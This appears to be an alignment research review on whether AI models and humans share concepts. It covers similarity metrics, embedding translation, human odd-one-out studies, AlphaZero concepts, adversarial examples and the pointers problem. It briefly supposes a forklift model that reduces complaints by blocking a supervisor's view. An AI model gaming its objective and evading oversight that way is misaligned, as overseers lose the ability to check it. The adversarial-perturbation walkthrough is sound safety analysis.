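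Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs the researchers use. In a larger collection, the ten nearest pictures are more similar to the original, so the test requires finer distinctions. On sets of everyday photographs with captions, the median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. That is about twice the chance level in the small set and 14 times in the large one, although the models share less than 1% of their nearest neighbours in the large set. The overlap between two copies of a Pythia model trained from different random starts was almost the same at every set size.

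In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues interpreted a similar collapse as a sign that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of that collapse to the change of scale. Either way, the forklift company can't rely on a high score from a small, varied collection, because its cameras produce thousands of nearly identical pictures of one aisle and the detector has to pick out the ones with a person in them.

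### Relations without distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA includes distant pairs of inputs and takes account of how far apart the inputs in each pair are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these differences. It links the inputs in each model by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all, and counts the links that appear in both models' trees. This measures connections across the whole collection without requiring distances to match.

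On the same 204 pairs of models, the overlap between trees generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The authors concluded that convergence is not merely local. But a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but whether this matching increases with model size was not established.

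You and colleagues also tried giving shared neighbours less weight when the models disagree about how far apart they are. At one setting, a 10% difference in distance cuts a neighbour's weight to about 0.39, and the score fell to 39% of its original value. At a stricter setting, where a 1% difference has about the same effect, the score fell to less than 6% of its original value. Any stricter test will lower the score, so it is more informative that the score's growth with model size also became weaker.

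Two models could rank all distances between inputs in the same order but give them different values, if one stretches large distances more than the other. Shi and colleagues tested whether this explains the mismatch between vision and language models. They fitted a straight line between the two sets of squared distances, then allowed any curve that preserves their order. The curve removed only about another 0.1% of the mismatch. The models therefore differ in which pairs of inputs they place further apart, not just in how they scale the distances.

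### Untrained networks

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models can have more similar representations before training than after. They ran 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between trained models was 0.612, compared with 0.864 for the same designs with random weights. Neighbour overlap (k = 5) was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. They concluded that much of the observed similarity comes from shared architecture, and that training drives models apart.

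However, an untrained network still responds to its input. Its random weights combine the words in a fixed way, so two questions with many words in common usually produce similar activations. Untrained networks probably all reflect this overlap in wording, which raises their similarity scores with each other. Training could lower the score even if it taught all the models to group questions by topic, because they might learn the topics imperfectly and stop grouping questions by wording. The result shows that a high raw score is not evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that models learn nothing in common. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would also help. If the similarity between trained models came only from their architecture, a trained model should resemble an untrained one as closely as it resembles another trained one.

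Calibration by shuffling doesn't solve this problem, because it tests only whether two sets of activations are related at all, and two untrained networks reading the same questions would easily pass. The comparison between pictures and captions is less vulnerable, because the two networks receive no common input. An untrained network has no obvious way to represent two pictures similarly just because their captions have similar meanings.

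Usama and Chang's other findings suggest that similar activations need not lead to similar answers. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the later layers. Models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong than on questions that most got right (0.897 versus 0.830). In mathematics, they were more alike on the questions that most got right, which Usama and Chang attribute to there being few methods of calculation that work.

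A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct made the right prediction for another model 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that the probe used changed at most 5.5% of answers on average. This is a reason for caution about premise 5 of the safety argument, because information that several models share may have little effect on what any of them does.

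### Translating without a dictionary

A method that translates one model's activations into another's is stronger evidence of similar representations than a similarity score. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a translator, called vec2vec, for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to find texts with similar meanings. The translator learns how two models' embeddings correspond from a million embeddings from one model and a million from the other, with no passage embedded by both.

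Its training combines several requirements:

- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should be unable to do so.
- Translating an embedding into the other format and back should recover the original.
- Texts that are close together before translation should remain close afterwards.

To test it, Jha and colleagues translated one model's embedding of a passage and checked whether the result was closer to the other model's embedding of that passage than to any of its embeddings of thousands of other texts. The training data were search questions and answers from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of correct matches for four pairs of embedding models.

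| Translation | Without translating | Questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTR to Granite | 0% | 99% | 98% | 51% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on the questions and answers ranged from 82% to 100% across all 20 combinations of five models. Six combinations were easy because they involved only GTE, Stella and E5, which all build on a network called BERT. Their embeddings already matched almost perfectly without a translator, probably because the models inherited the same coordinates. The results for the other 14 are more impressive because matching without a translator failed completely.

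*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) found that a linear transformation is enough to translate one model's embeddings into another's. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters and compares the distances between them. For example, if one model's football cluster is near its basketball cluster and far from its tax law cluster, the method looks for three clusters in the other model with the same arrangement. It uses this rough match to calculate a rotation, which it then refines. Dar reports that the method is at least as accurate as vec2vec, uses 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, and runs on an ordinary processor.

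The translation that premise 4 requires therefore exists between these models. It is simple, and no obstacle like the one-way permutation prevents us from finding it. Because a rotation preserves all distances, its success also suggests that distances match much better between embedding models than between vision and language models.

But the models are similar to begin with, since all of them are transformers trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. Training the translator was also unstable, so they ran it from several random starts and kept the best result. The failure on medical records shows that a translation can work for most texts but fail in a specialised field, perhaps because the records resemble one another far more than search questions do.

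### Reality, human data or architecture

Three explanations could account for the similarities, each with different consequences for safety. If reality itself causes networks to converge, convergence should extend to systems that learn mainly from their own sensors. If the cause is shared human-made data, convergence should hold for models trained on human text and pictures but might not for other models. If the cause is architecture, we can learn little about the world from the convergence, and a new design could end it.

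Huh and colleagues think models learn similar representations because they are learning about the same reality. They argue that few representations can support many different tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions. Their best evidence is the agreement between representations learned from pictures and from text. For example, they calculated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and found that language models trained only on text arranged the colours in roughly the same way.

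Yet the people who wrote the text could see the colours. People also chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. A model might therefore learn which things people talk about together rather than which things belong together in nature. Usama and Chang cite work by Li and colleagues that identifies overlap between datasets and tasks as a cause of similarity. Huh and colleagues mention that AI researchers also influence the models, because they often try to build systems that think like people and they prefer designs that suit the available hardware.

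Judging by the untrained networks, architecture probably explains much of the similarity between language models that process the same text. It explains less of the similarity between representations of pictures and representations of their captions. The test inputs also matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* points out that activations depend on both the network and the data it processes, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why they align.

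To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train networks from scratch and vary one factor at a time. They could use recordings from cameras and microphones on wandering robots, so that nobody chooses what to record. They could also build two simulated worlds with the same objects but different regularities, such as dark clouds bringing rain in one and dry weather in the other. They would need to compare each score with the score for untrained networks of the same designs.

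| Networks compared | If reality is the cause | If human data are the cause | If architecture is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar designs, overlapping human-made data | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Different designs, separate robot recordings of one world | Similar | Different | Different |
| Same design, trained in different simulated worlds | Different | Different | Similar |

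Most of the evidence so far belongs in the top row, where all three explanations make the same prediction. Experiments for the other rows would also need to use the same training method throughout, because researchers could otherwise mistake an effect of training for a difference between worlds. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks on data from one source. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs they compared at each sample size met their standard for matching distances. With the penalty and enough data, nearly all did.

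The robot recordings would be especially relevant to the forklift company, whose model has to predict what will happen after each action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models (2026)* describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for such models.

### Why average similarity is not enough

Even a nearly perfect score would not show that a particular concept has a translation. Suppose model A stores 100 independent features, all equally variable, and one of them is whether a person is in the aisle. Model B stores an unrelated feature in place of that one, and its other 99 features are the same as model A's. With many inputs, their CKA is 0.99, although model B contains no information about people. If the two models instead share only the feature for people, their CKA is 0.01, although that concept translates perfectly.

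When vec2vec translated embeddings from GTR to E5, the average cosine similarity between the translation and the correct embedding was almost the same for questions and answers (0.83) as for medical records (0.82). However, the share of correct matches fell from 84% for questions and answers to 1% for medical records.

The scores also don't show whether two networks divide the world into the same concepts. In the earlier gear example, a network that stores speed and temperature has the same distances and dot products as one that stores the two mixtures, so neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1. Similarity scores therefore can't test subclaim 1b, that natural abstractions form a discrete set.

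*The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* argues that similarity measures also can't settle what a representation is about, because they can't resolve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network responds the same way to people and mannequins, its concept could be "person", in which case it mistakes mannequins for people, or "person or mannequin", in which case it makes no mistake. Two networks that respond alike will get a high similarity score whichever concept we attribute to them.

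At most, similarity between models gives the forklift company a reason to expect that a translation for "person" will be easy to find. The company would still need the tests of that concept described earlier.

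## Evidence that models share human concepts of things

Networks could agree closely with one another and still differ from people, especially if developers trained them in similar ways. Researchers have therefore compared networks with people directly, using similarity judgements, categories and brain scans.

### Picking the odd one out

In the most widely used test, a participant sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. They belong together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which is closer to milk.

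The main collection of human choices covers 1,854 objects and 4.7 million triplets, judged by 12,340 people online. Over a billion triplets are possible, so people have judged fewer than one in 200. To predict the rest, researchers give each object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. If Sᵢⱼ is the dot product of the lists for objects i and j, the predicted probability that someone pairs i with j and rejects k is

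exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

With made-up weights for food, drink and furniture, a tomato might be (1.5, 0, 0), milk (1, 1.5, 0), a table (0, 0, 2) and wine (0.5, 1.5, 0). People would then pair the tomato with the milk 69% of the time if the third object is the table, but only 20% of the time if it is the wine.

A computer adjusts the weights until they fit the choices, and researchers then name each dimension after the objects that score highest on it. For people, this gives 66 dimensions. The list in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) includes "animal-related", "valuable or precious" and "wood-related or brown".

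In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same test to GPT-3.5, using descriptions of the pictures, and to Gemini Pro Vision, using the pictures themselves. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human number. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things. The models had some narrower dimensions that people lacked, such as headwear and livestock.

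Learning from text may explain part of the difference. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people with language models on about 4,442 words. The models did worse on features tied to the senses and to movement. But Gemini relied less than people did on colour and shape even though it was given the pictures.

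These dimensions are weaker evidence for a discrete set of shared concepts than they appear. The predicted choices depend only on dot products, so dimensions that mix "food" and "drink", like the mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature, could fit the choices equally well. The method avoids such mixtures by requiring weights that are never negative and mostly near zero. The dimensions are therefore separate and readable partly because of the method, for people as well as models.

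Du and colleagues also directly compared human and model similarities between 48 objects, using two open models. The similarities implied by the models' choices correlated with the human ones at 0.70 for Qwen2-VL and 0.51 for Llama 3.1. When they measured similarity from the models' activations instead, the correlations were 0.42 for Qwen2-VL and 0.49 for Llama 3.1. Qwen2-VL's choices were therefore more like a person's than a simple comparison of its activations would suggest.

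The human concepts may still be in the activations despite that gap, because a simple comparison gives every direction in the network the same importance, including directions that people ignore. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, fitted a linear transformation to human judgements from one dataset and found that it substantially improved agreement on two others. This is encouraging for premise 4 of the safety argument, because a simple translation carried over to new data. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

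Even a perfect model of human concepts couldn't predict every choice, because people disagree. The best possible accuracy on these triplets is about 67%, and guessing gives 33%. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a vision model trained on the human choices. The model reached 61.7%, about 85% of the way from guessing to the best possible accuracy.

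### The same choice for different reasons

A network can pick the same odd one out as a person but for a different reason. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, an older image classifier. They simulated its choices by comparing its activations for 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects, then recovered 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

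The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80. But dimensions that looked alike often covered different things. One of the network's dimensions seemed to be about animals, yet it was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. An animal detector built from this dimension might work well on most zoo photographs but wrongly report an animal in an empty cage.

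Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which ones mattered for each choice. People relied mostly on what an object is, while the network relied more on what it looks like. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did, though the difference was smaller for CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions.

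This kind of analysis still needs human raters. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports an attempt to automate it with recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They described 1,059 dimensions from vision models, and language models scored the descriptions to classify each dimension as semantic, visual, both or neither. The assigned class matched the human raters' majority choice for 52% of dimensions.

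A concept should also stay the same when the question changes. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested this by asking people and GPT-3 to list features of objects, and to judge triplets and rate pairs of objects for similarity. GPT-3's triplet choices explained 80% of the variation in the similarities derived from human triplet choices. But while the human results were consistent across tasks, one set of similarities from GPT-3 explained less than half of the variation in two of its other sets. GPT-3 is now several generations old, but the test is still useful, because if a model's concept of "person" changes with the prompt, there is no single latent to translate.

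### Categories and typical examples

Similarity judgements don't determine the boundaries between categories. Du and colleagues tested these boundaries by assigning each of 1,112 objects to the nearest of 18 category averages. This method gave the right category for 87% of objects using the human dimensions, 83% using GPT-3.5's and 78% using Gemini's.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used data on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how well each item fit its category. For example, people consider a robin a very typical bird. The researchers took each item's embedding from more than 40 language models, grouped the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, and compared the clusters with those categories.

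The score is 0 when the models' groupings agree with human groupings no better than chance, and 1 when the groupings are identical. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large scored 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the order with human ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. However, they used one fixed formula to measure typicality in every model. A fitted probe might do better, and a model might rank birds correctly if asked.

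They also concluded that models compress information more efficiently than people do. Their measure adds two quantities, and a lower total counts as more efficient compression. The first is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is, which is 3 bits when 48 items are divided into eight equal categories. The second is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. The models' clusters had a lower total than the human categories. But the clustering method, k-means, minimises these same squared distances, which gives the clusters a built-in advantage, so the result is weak evidence that people and models organise concepts on different principles.

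The finding about typicality is more relevant to the forklift company, because a detector is most likely to fail on unusual examples. A standing adult in good light is a typical example of a person. A worker crouching behind a pallet or carrying a sheet of plywood is less typical, and a mannequin is just outside the category. A model could classify nearly all ordinary clips the way people do and still misclassify borderline cases like these.

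### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023. In 22 of them, researchers gave the same text, sounds or pictures to people and to a model, then fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the scans. The model's brain score measures how accurately this map predicts the scans.

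The evidence on model size is mixed. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, and in one of them each doubling of size improved prediction by about the same amount. But a wider network also gives the linear map more inputs. Lin and colleagues corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same width, and the advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed.

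Better prediction of text doesn't always raise the brain score either. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, an amount comparable to a child's experience of language, scored almost as high as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports a link between scale and brain alignment, but that neither size nor prediction accuracy fully explains the alignment.

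The pattern across layers is more consistent. Middle layers usually match the brain best, while the last layers seem to specialise in the model's training task, such as predicting the next word. Probes for correct answers in the deliberately unreliable language models described earlier also worked especially well in the middle layers. The middle layers are therefore a good place for a company to start looking for human concepts in a language model.

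These results don't identify any particular concept. A linear map can predict scans well on average even if it misses the concept "person", and two networks can have a high similarity score without sharing that concept. The studies also differ in their data and methods, so López-Cardona and colleagues treat the effects of size and depth as qualitative patterns.

### Whether agreement grows with capability

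Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the size and design of vision models had almost no effect on how well the models agreed with people, while the training data and objective had much larger effects. If the structure of the world leads learners to human concepts, we might instead expect more capable models to agree with people more.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, found something similar for 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model judged 35,000 triplets drawn from 128 objects. Model size had little influence on agreement with human judgments once they took other features into account. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was one of the strongest predictors of agreement. Scores on standard benchmarks were only partly related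 to agreement.

Instruction tuning could raise agreement with human judgements by changing the model's concepts, or only by helping the model understand the question. It also usually relies on answers that people wrote or preferred, so it may teach models to judge as people do. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence that the structure of the world leads models to human concepts.

Newer models seem to agree with people more than older ones. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that similarity ratings from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were highly but not perfectly aligned with human ratings. Several open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were also better aligned than the much larger GPT-3.5. The models had trouble reproducing the differences between individual people, which matters if a safety measure has to respect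 individuals' concepts as well as the average person's.

There seem to be no comparable results for the most capable models of 2026, so we don't know whether agreement eventually levels off or falls. We may not be able to find out with the odd-one-out test. People disagree about which item is the odd one out, and this limits how high a model can score at predicting their choices. If a later model draws finer distinctions than people do, its score may fall, and we couldn't tell from the score alone whether it has lost the human concepts or added new ones.

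### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, McGrath and colleagues found human-like chess concepts in its network in 2022. Training on human data can't explain this overlap, though people and AlphaZero share the board, the rules and the aim of winning.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished move sequences it preferred from those it rejected. They then kept only the directions that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples.

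Four grandmasters tried to learn these concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the study's reported percentages and its design.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in puzzles |
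| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one by only a single puzzle. There was no comparison group, so easier puzzles in the last round could explain some of the gain.

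One concept combined improving your own pieces with restricting your opponent's. In one variation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop to get a lasting advantage, contrary to the usual advice about trading pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

Other lessons failed. One concept involved valuing space on the board above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying this concept but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that players sometimes favored familiar strategies over the new concept.

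The study is relevant to subclaim 1c, that most general-purpose systems can learn all the natural abstractions. The grandmasters improved after seeing only four worked examples of each concept. If AlphaZero's concepts had been completely alien, such a short lesson should have helped them very little. This suggests that when a model has a concept with no human counterpart, people may be able to learn it instead of translating it into concepts they already have.

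However, Schut and colleagues had already discarded concepts that another program couldn't learn, and their method could find only concepts that correspond to a direction in the network. The results therefore show that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share of them. The pupils were also among the world's best chess players, and few fields have human experts so close to the AI system's level. Finally, choosing the same moves as AlphaZero doesn't prove that a player has the same concept.

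### Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Most comparisons between people and models use common words or clear photographs of familiar objects. Agreement can be much weaker on other tests. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* describes a test with 32 pictures of one shape in different materials. GPT-4o and people picked the same odd one out in 47% of triplets, compared with 33% by chance. Disagreement among people probably explains some of the mismatches.

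Models can also struggle with unfamiliar uses of familiar objects. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* tested models from the time of GPT-4. GPT-4 chose the right object 83% of the time when matching things that usually go together, such as a ruler and a compass, but 76% of the time when choosing an object for a new purpose. People did better than the models on the second task. Current models may have closed the gap, but knowing what usually goes with an object is different from knowing what the object can do.

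Adversarial examples are a more serious problem. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a model give the wrong answer. A simple detector shows how this is possible. It multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.0001 or −0.0001. It then adds up the results and reports a person if the total is above zero.

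Suppose a picture of a worker scores 0.5. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 1, and the detector reports an empty aisle. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.001. So the company could test the detector on any amount of slightly noisy footage without discovering the problem.

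A human viewer still sees the same worker in the altered picture. The detector's concept of "person", however, depends on a faint pattern across the whole image that is unrelated to people. That pattern almost never occurs in ordinary footage, so the detector's concept appears to match the human one.

The theorems on natural latents don't rule this out, because the agents may assign altered pictures zero probability, or too little to affect the average error. An attacker can then make these pictures common.

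Closer agreement with people may make models more robust. Mahner and colleagues cite studies in which training networks to match human judgements had this effect, and Studdiford and colleagues cite work linking human-like representations to resistance against adversarial examples. But some small change could still fool a more robust detector. Skill doesn't guarantee robustness either. Schut and colleagues cite evidence that even AlphaZero may be vulnerable to adversarial changes.

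The forklift company would have to search for such failures by adjusting pictures of workers until the detector no longer reports a person, then asking people what they see. If people still see a worker, the company should check whether the truck's driving model also behaves as if the aisle were empty. If it does, the mismatch is probably in the model's own concept. If the model still brakes for the worker, the translation may be at fault, and the company may be able to find a better one.

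## Values and agents as the hardest cases

Most of the evidence so far concerns things that people can photograph, such as dogs, tools and workers in an aisle. Even if AI and human concepts of these things matched perfectly, much of what people want from an AI system would depend on other concepts. The forklift company wants its trucks to avoid workers, but it also wants to be sure that a truck hasn't learned to reduce complaints by blocking the supervisor's view. To be sure of that, it needs concepts of what people value and of what the truck's model is trying to do.

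*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell's usual examples, which are gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate about alignment depends on concepts like these.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth imagines an AI system that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One of these worlds has a genocide in a remote country. If each picture has a 2% chance of showing any sign of it, someone who looks at ten pictures will miss it 82% of the time and rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. When they see a mass grave, it will probably be in a picture of a news report, so the system may conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

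Wentworth concluded that the inputs to a person's values are latent variables in that person's own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The inputs can't just be what the person sees, because someone can want killings not to happen whether or not they ever hear about them. They also can't be a complete physical description of the world, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. An ideally rational person would choose the action a that maximises E[u(L) | a], where L stands for the latents, u gives the value of each possible state of them, and the expectation uses the person's own probabilities.

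The pointers problem is to find what the latent variables in a person's world model that their values depend on correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. If an AI system adopts the person's model, it also adopts the model's mistakes. If it uses a better model, the latent variables may not exist there, as when somebody values the happiness of ghosts. Asking people to rank the system's actions doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone who lived before modern biology, for example, could not have judged a plan that relied on genetic engineering.

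The translation theorem solves part of the problem, because a natural latent has a counterpart in any model that makes the same predictions and whose latents mediate. But that counterpart may preserve little of what the original concept meant. Suppose a man hears creaks in the attic and feels draughts on the stairs, always on the same nights, and explains both by a restless ghost. An AI system explains them by the wind. If either sign alone is enough to identify these nights, and nothing else connects the two, then by the theorem "the ghost is restless" translates as "the wind is blowing". This translation is perfect for predicting creaks, but a system that used it to bring the ghost peace would draught-proof the house, because the translation omits the man's belief that something in the attic can suffer, which was the reason he cared.

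### What one person's choices reveal

We have to name the observables before we can ask whether a value is a natural latent. They could be a person's choices in two settings, such as a woman's lunches in the canteen and her weekly shopping. Let the latent be whether she cares about animals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she does and, independently, a 50% chance that she is short of money. If either is true, she usually chooses vegetarian food, which is cheaper. Otherwise she usually chooses meat. Exceptions are random, and we see enough of her choices in each setting to know her habit.

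"She usually eats vegetarian food" is then a natural latent, but "she cares about animals" fails both conditions. If she eats vegetarian food, there is still a one-in-three chance that she doesn't care about animals, so each setting leaves an average of 0.69 bits of uncertainty about her values. Mediation also fails, with an average error of 0.5 bits, because even if we know that she doesn't care about animals, we can still tell from her lunches whether she is short of money, and therefore what she will buy at the weekend.

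So the theorem guarantees a translation of her habit but not of her value, and the two can lead to different choices when her circumstances change. Suppose she has been eating vegetarian food and then gets a better-paid job. A shopping assistant that had mistaken the habit for a value would keep ordering lentils, even though there is a one-in-three chance that she would rather have meat.

We could instead make the lunches free and replace the shopping with her choice between leather and canvas shoes at the same price. Money no longer matters, but suppose there is a 50% chance that she dislikes the taste of meat. Her shoes reveal whether she cares about animals, while her lunches reveal only whether she has at least one of the two reasons to avoid meat. Taste doesn't affect her choice of shoes, so mediation holds, but redundancy fails for the lunches.

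| Observables | Mediation error of "she cares about animals" | Redundancy errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lunches and shopping, both affected by money | 0.50 bits | 0.69 and 0.69 bits |
| Free lunches and shoes, with taste affecting the lunches | 0 bits | 0.69 and 0 bits |
| Free lunches and shoes, for someone known to like meat | 0 bits | 0 and 0 bits |

The numbers are invented, but the difficulty is probably common. Similar settings tend to share causes other than the value, which breaks mediation. In very different settings, each choice tends to have its own causes, which breaks redundancy. The last row works only because we assumed that nothing else affects her choices.

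Some values affect no choices. Wentworth's example is the happiness of people he will never meet or influence. Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour reveals nothing about how much it values what it can't affect. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a 2023 workshop paper by de Font-Reaulx, defines the value generalization problem as predicting the rest of someone's values from the limited sample their behaviour reveals. He argues that human values have an underlying structure that makes this prediction possible. If he is right, a few underlying quantities might influence many choices, which would make redundancy easier to satisfy.

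Wentworth was more optimistic about values in *Alignment By Default*, also from 2020. Trained networks often represent "tree" in a simple way, such as a single direction in their activations, whereas a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees in a form that nobody could easily find. He expected networks to represent "human" simply too, and thought that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to make predictions would represent human values simply. His main doubt was how to treat properties of natural abstractions, rather than the abstractions themselves. He has since said that he is more confident about the things people care about than about "human values" as a concept in its own right.

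The observables in that argument are different people, rather than one person's choices. Two strangers on different continents might both dislike pain and be attached to their children. A latent over many people could capture these shared values, but it would leave out whatever distinguishes one person's values from another's.

### Concepts that depend on the mind using them

In his 2024 reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky objects that sharing a world with people gives an AI system a reason to share only some of their concepts. He expects noticeable overlap in concepts used simply to predict nature, such as electrons, and less overlap in concepts tied to action. "Chair" may be one of the latter, since stools, rocking chairs and aircraft seats have little in common except that each seats one person. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose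 boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them.

Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". People notice how much effort a problem takes, but an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might classify problems by which of seven methods works on them, or only by whether it can predict the answer. Yudkowsky allowed that this concept might be general enough to have a counterpart in the AI anyway. He considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

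Another participant gave two reasons for counting values as reflective. Much of what people want concerns their own feelings, and they also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that minimises blue in the universe has a goal that involves the robot itself only if the robot is blue. Corrigibility raises similar difficulties. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a corrigible system as one that helps people get what they want without pushing them. Such a system must distinguish informing someone from manipulating them, which depends on how human minds work and which changes of mind people would endorse.

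One answer is that a concept can be reflective for us without being reflective for an AI system. What most people find easy to understand is a fact about people, who are part of the system's environment, whereas "easy for me to understand" depends on the speaker. For example, if X₁ is how long one large group of people takes to read a page, and X₂ is how many mistakes another group makes when questioned about it, the page's difficulty is probably close to a natural latent. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter, argued similarly that he could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy or ethical without using the mental machinery he uses to reflect on himself.

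This is a good answer to the claim that an AI system couldn't have the concept at all. But the system would have it only as a fact about people, and might not use it when judging its own plans. Its data would also come from pages people have read, whereas developers would most want to know whether people could understand a plan unlike any they had seen.

Human minds also differ from one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, saw the disagreement as one of degree and asked how much difference is too much. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* also prompted a dispute about "marriage", which one participant had listed as non-reflective along with "apple" and "gluon". Martin Randall replied that after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while he would say they had. An AI system could handle this case with separate concepts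 of marriage for church law and civil law.

Honesty is harder to divide in this way. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* asked whether it is dishonest to put out poisoned bait that ants mistake for food. He thought not, because people don't communicate with ants, and he worried that a superintelligence might regard people the same way. Another commenter distinguished an ambush in war from a false white flag, since both sides benefit from a trusted way to surrender. A third argued that "dishonest" partly means "bad", so an ambush that we approve of is at most a borderline case of dishonesty. If so, a system must be able to predict what people approve of to find the boundary of "honesty".

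### Predicting values that may not be coherent

Commenting on Wentworth's comparison of his views with Yudkowsky's, Lucius Bushnaq argued that a system that predicts people has a reason to represent their values, because treating people as if they pursued goals is an efficient way to predict them. He expects advanced systems to represent even how a person's values are likely to change. For example, as he watches his cousin grow up, he finds it useful to have some idea of what the cousin will care about later.

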